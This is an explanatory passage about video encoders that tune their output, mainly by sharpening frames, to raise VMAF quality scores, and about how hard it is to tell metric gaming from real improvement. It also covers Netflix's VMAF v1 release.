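Encoders run such searches too. Code published by AOMedia, the industry group behind the AV1 video format, sharpens a frame a little more at each step, recalculates VMAF and stops when the score falls or after about 20 steps. Siniukov and colleagues cite work on this encoder in which preprocessing cut the bit rate by 37.91% at equal VMAF, while choosing the encoder's settings to suit VMAF cut it by only 4.69%. Most of the apparent saving therefore came from altering the picture before compression. AOMedia's *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode* later added a mode for the repaired metric.

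An encoder can raise its VMAF score without computing VMAF. *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, by Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner, describes a setting for another AV1 encoder, SVT-AV1, that sharpens every frame because sharpening is known to raise VMAF. It sharpens noisy frames less and limits the change to each pixel, partly to protect PSNR.

Anyone can see in the code of these open-source encoders that VMAF is the target. With a closed product, an outsider sees only a sharpened picture and a high score, and can't tell whether the developers wanted to please viewers or raise the score. *A Tri-Dynamic Preprocessing Framework for UGC Video Compression* (2025) reports that its method gained less VMAF than a competing one in some categories of video, and attributes this to a "slight hack" of the metric. That is plausible, but the competing method's pictures might also have been better. Even public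 code doesn't show that viewers lost anything, since mild sharpening can be welcome. Finding out would take a blind comparison of the same videos, encoded at the same file size with and without the tuning.

Netflix released a new version, VMAF v1, in June 2026. According to Bampis and colleagues, the old version tended to favour too high a resolution at low bit rates, because it penalised lost detail more than blocky artefacts. The new one adds a measure of such artefacts. It also switches NEG on by default, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of Netflix's announcement. *JEVQA* (2026), a study of a new model for predicting video quality, uses VMAF v1 scores as the ground truth for 1,936 encoded videos, so the model could learn any remaining errors in VMAF along with its strengths.
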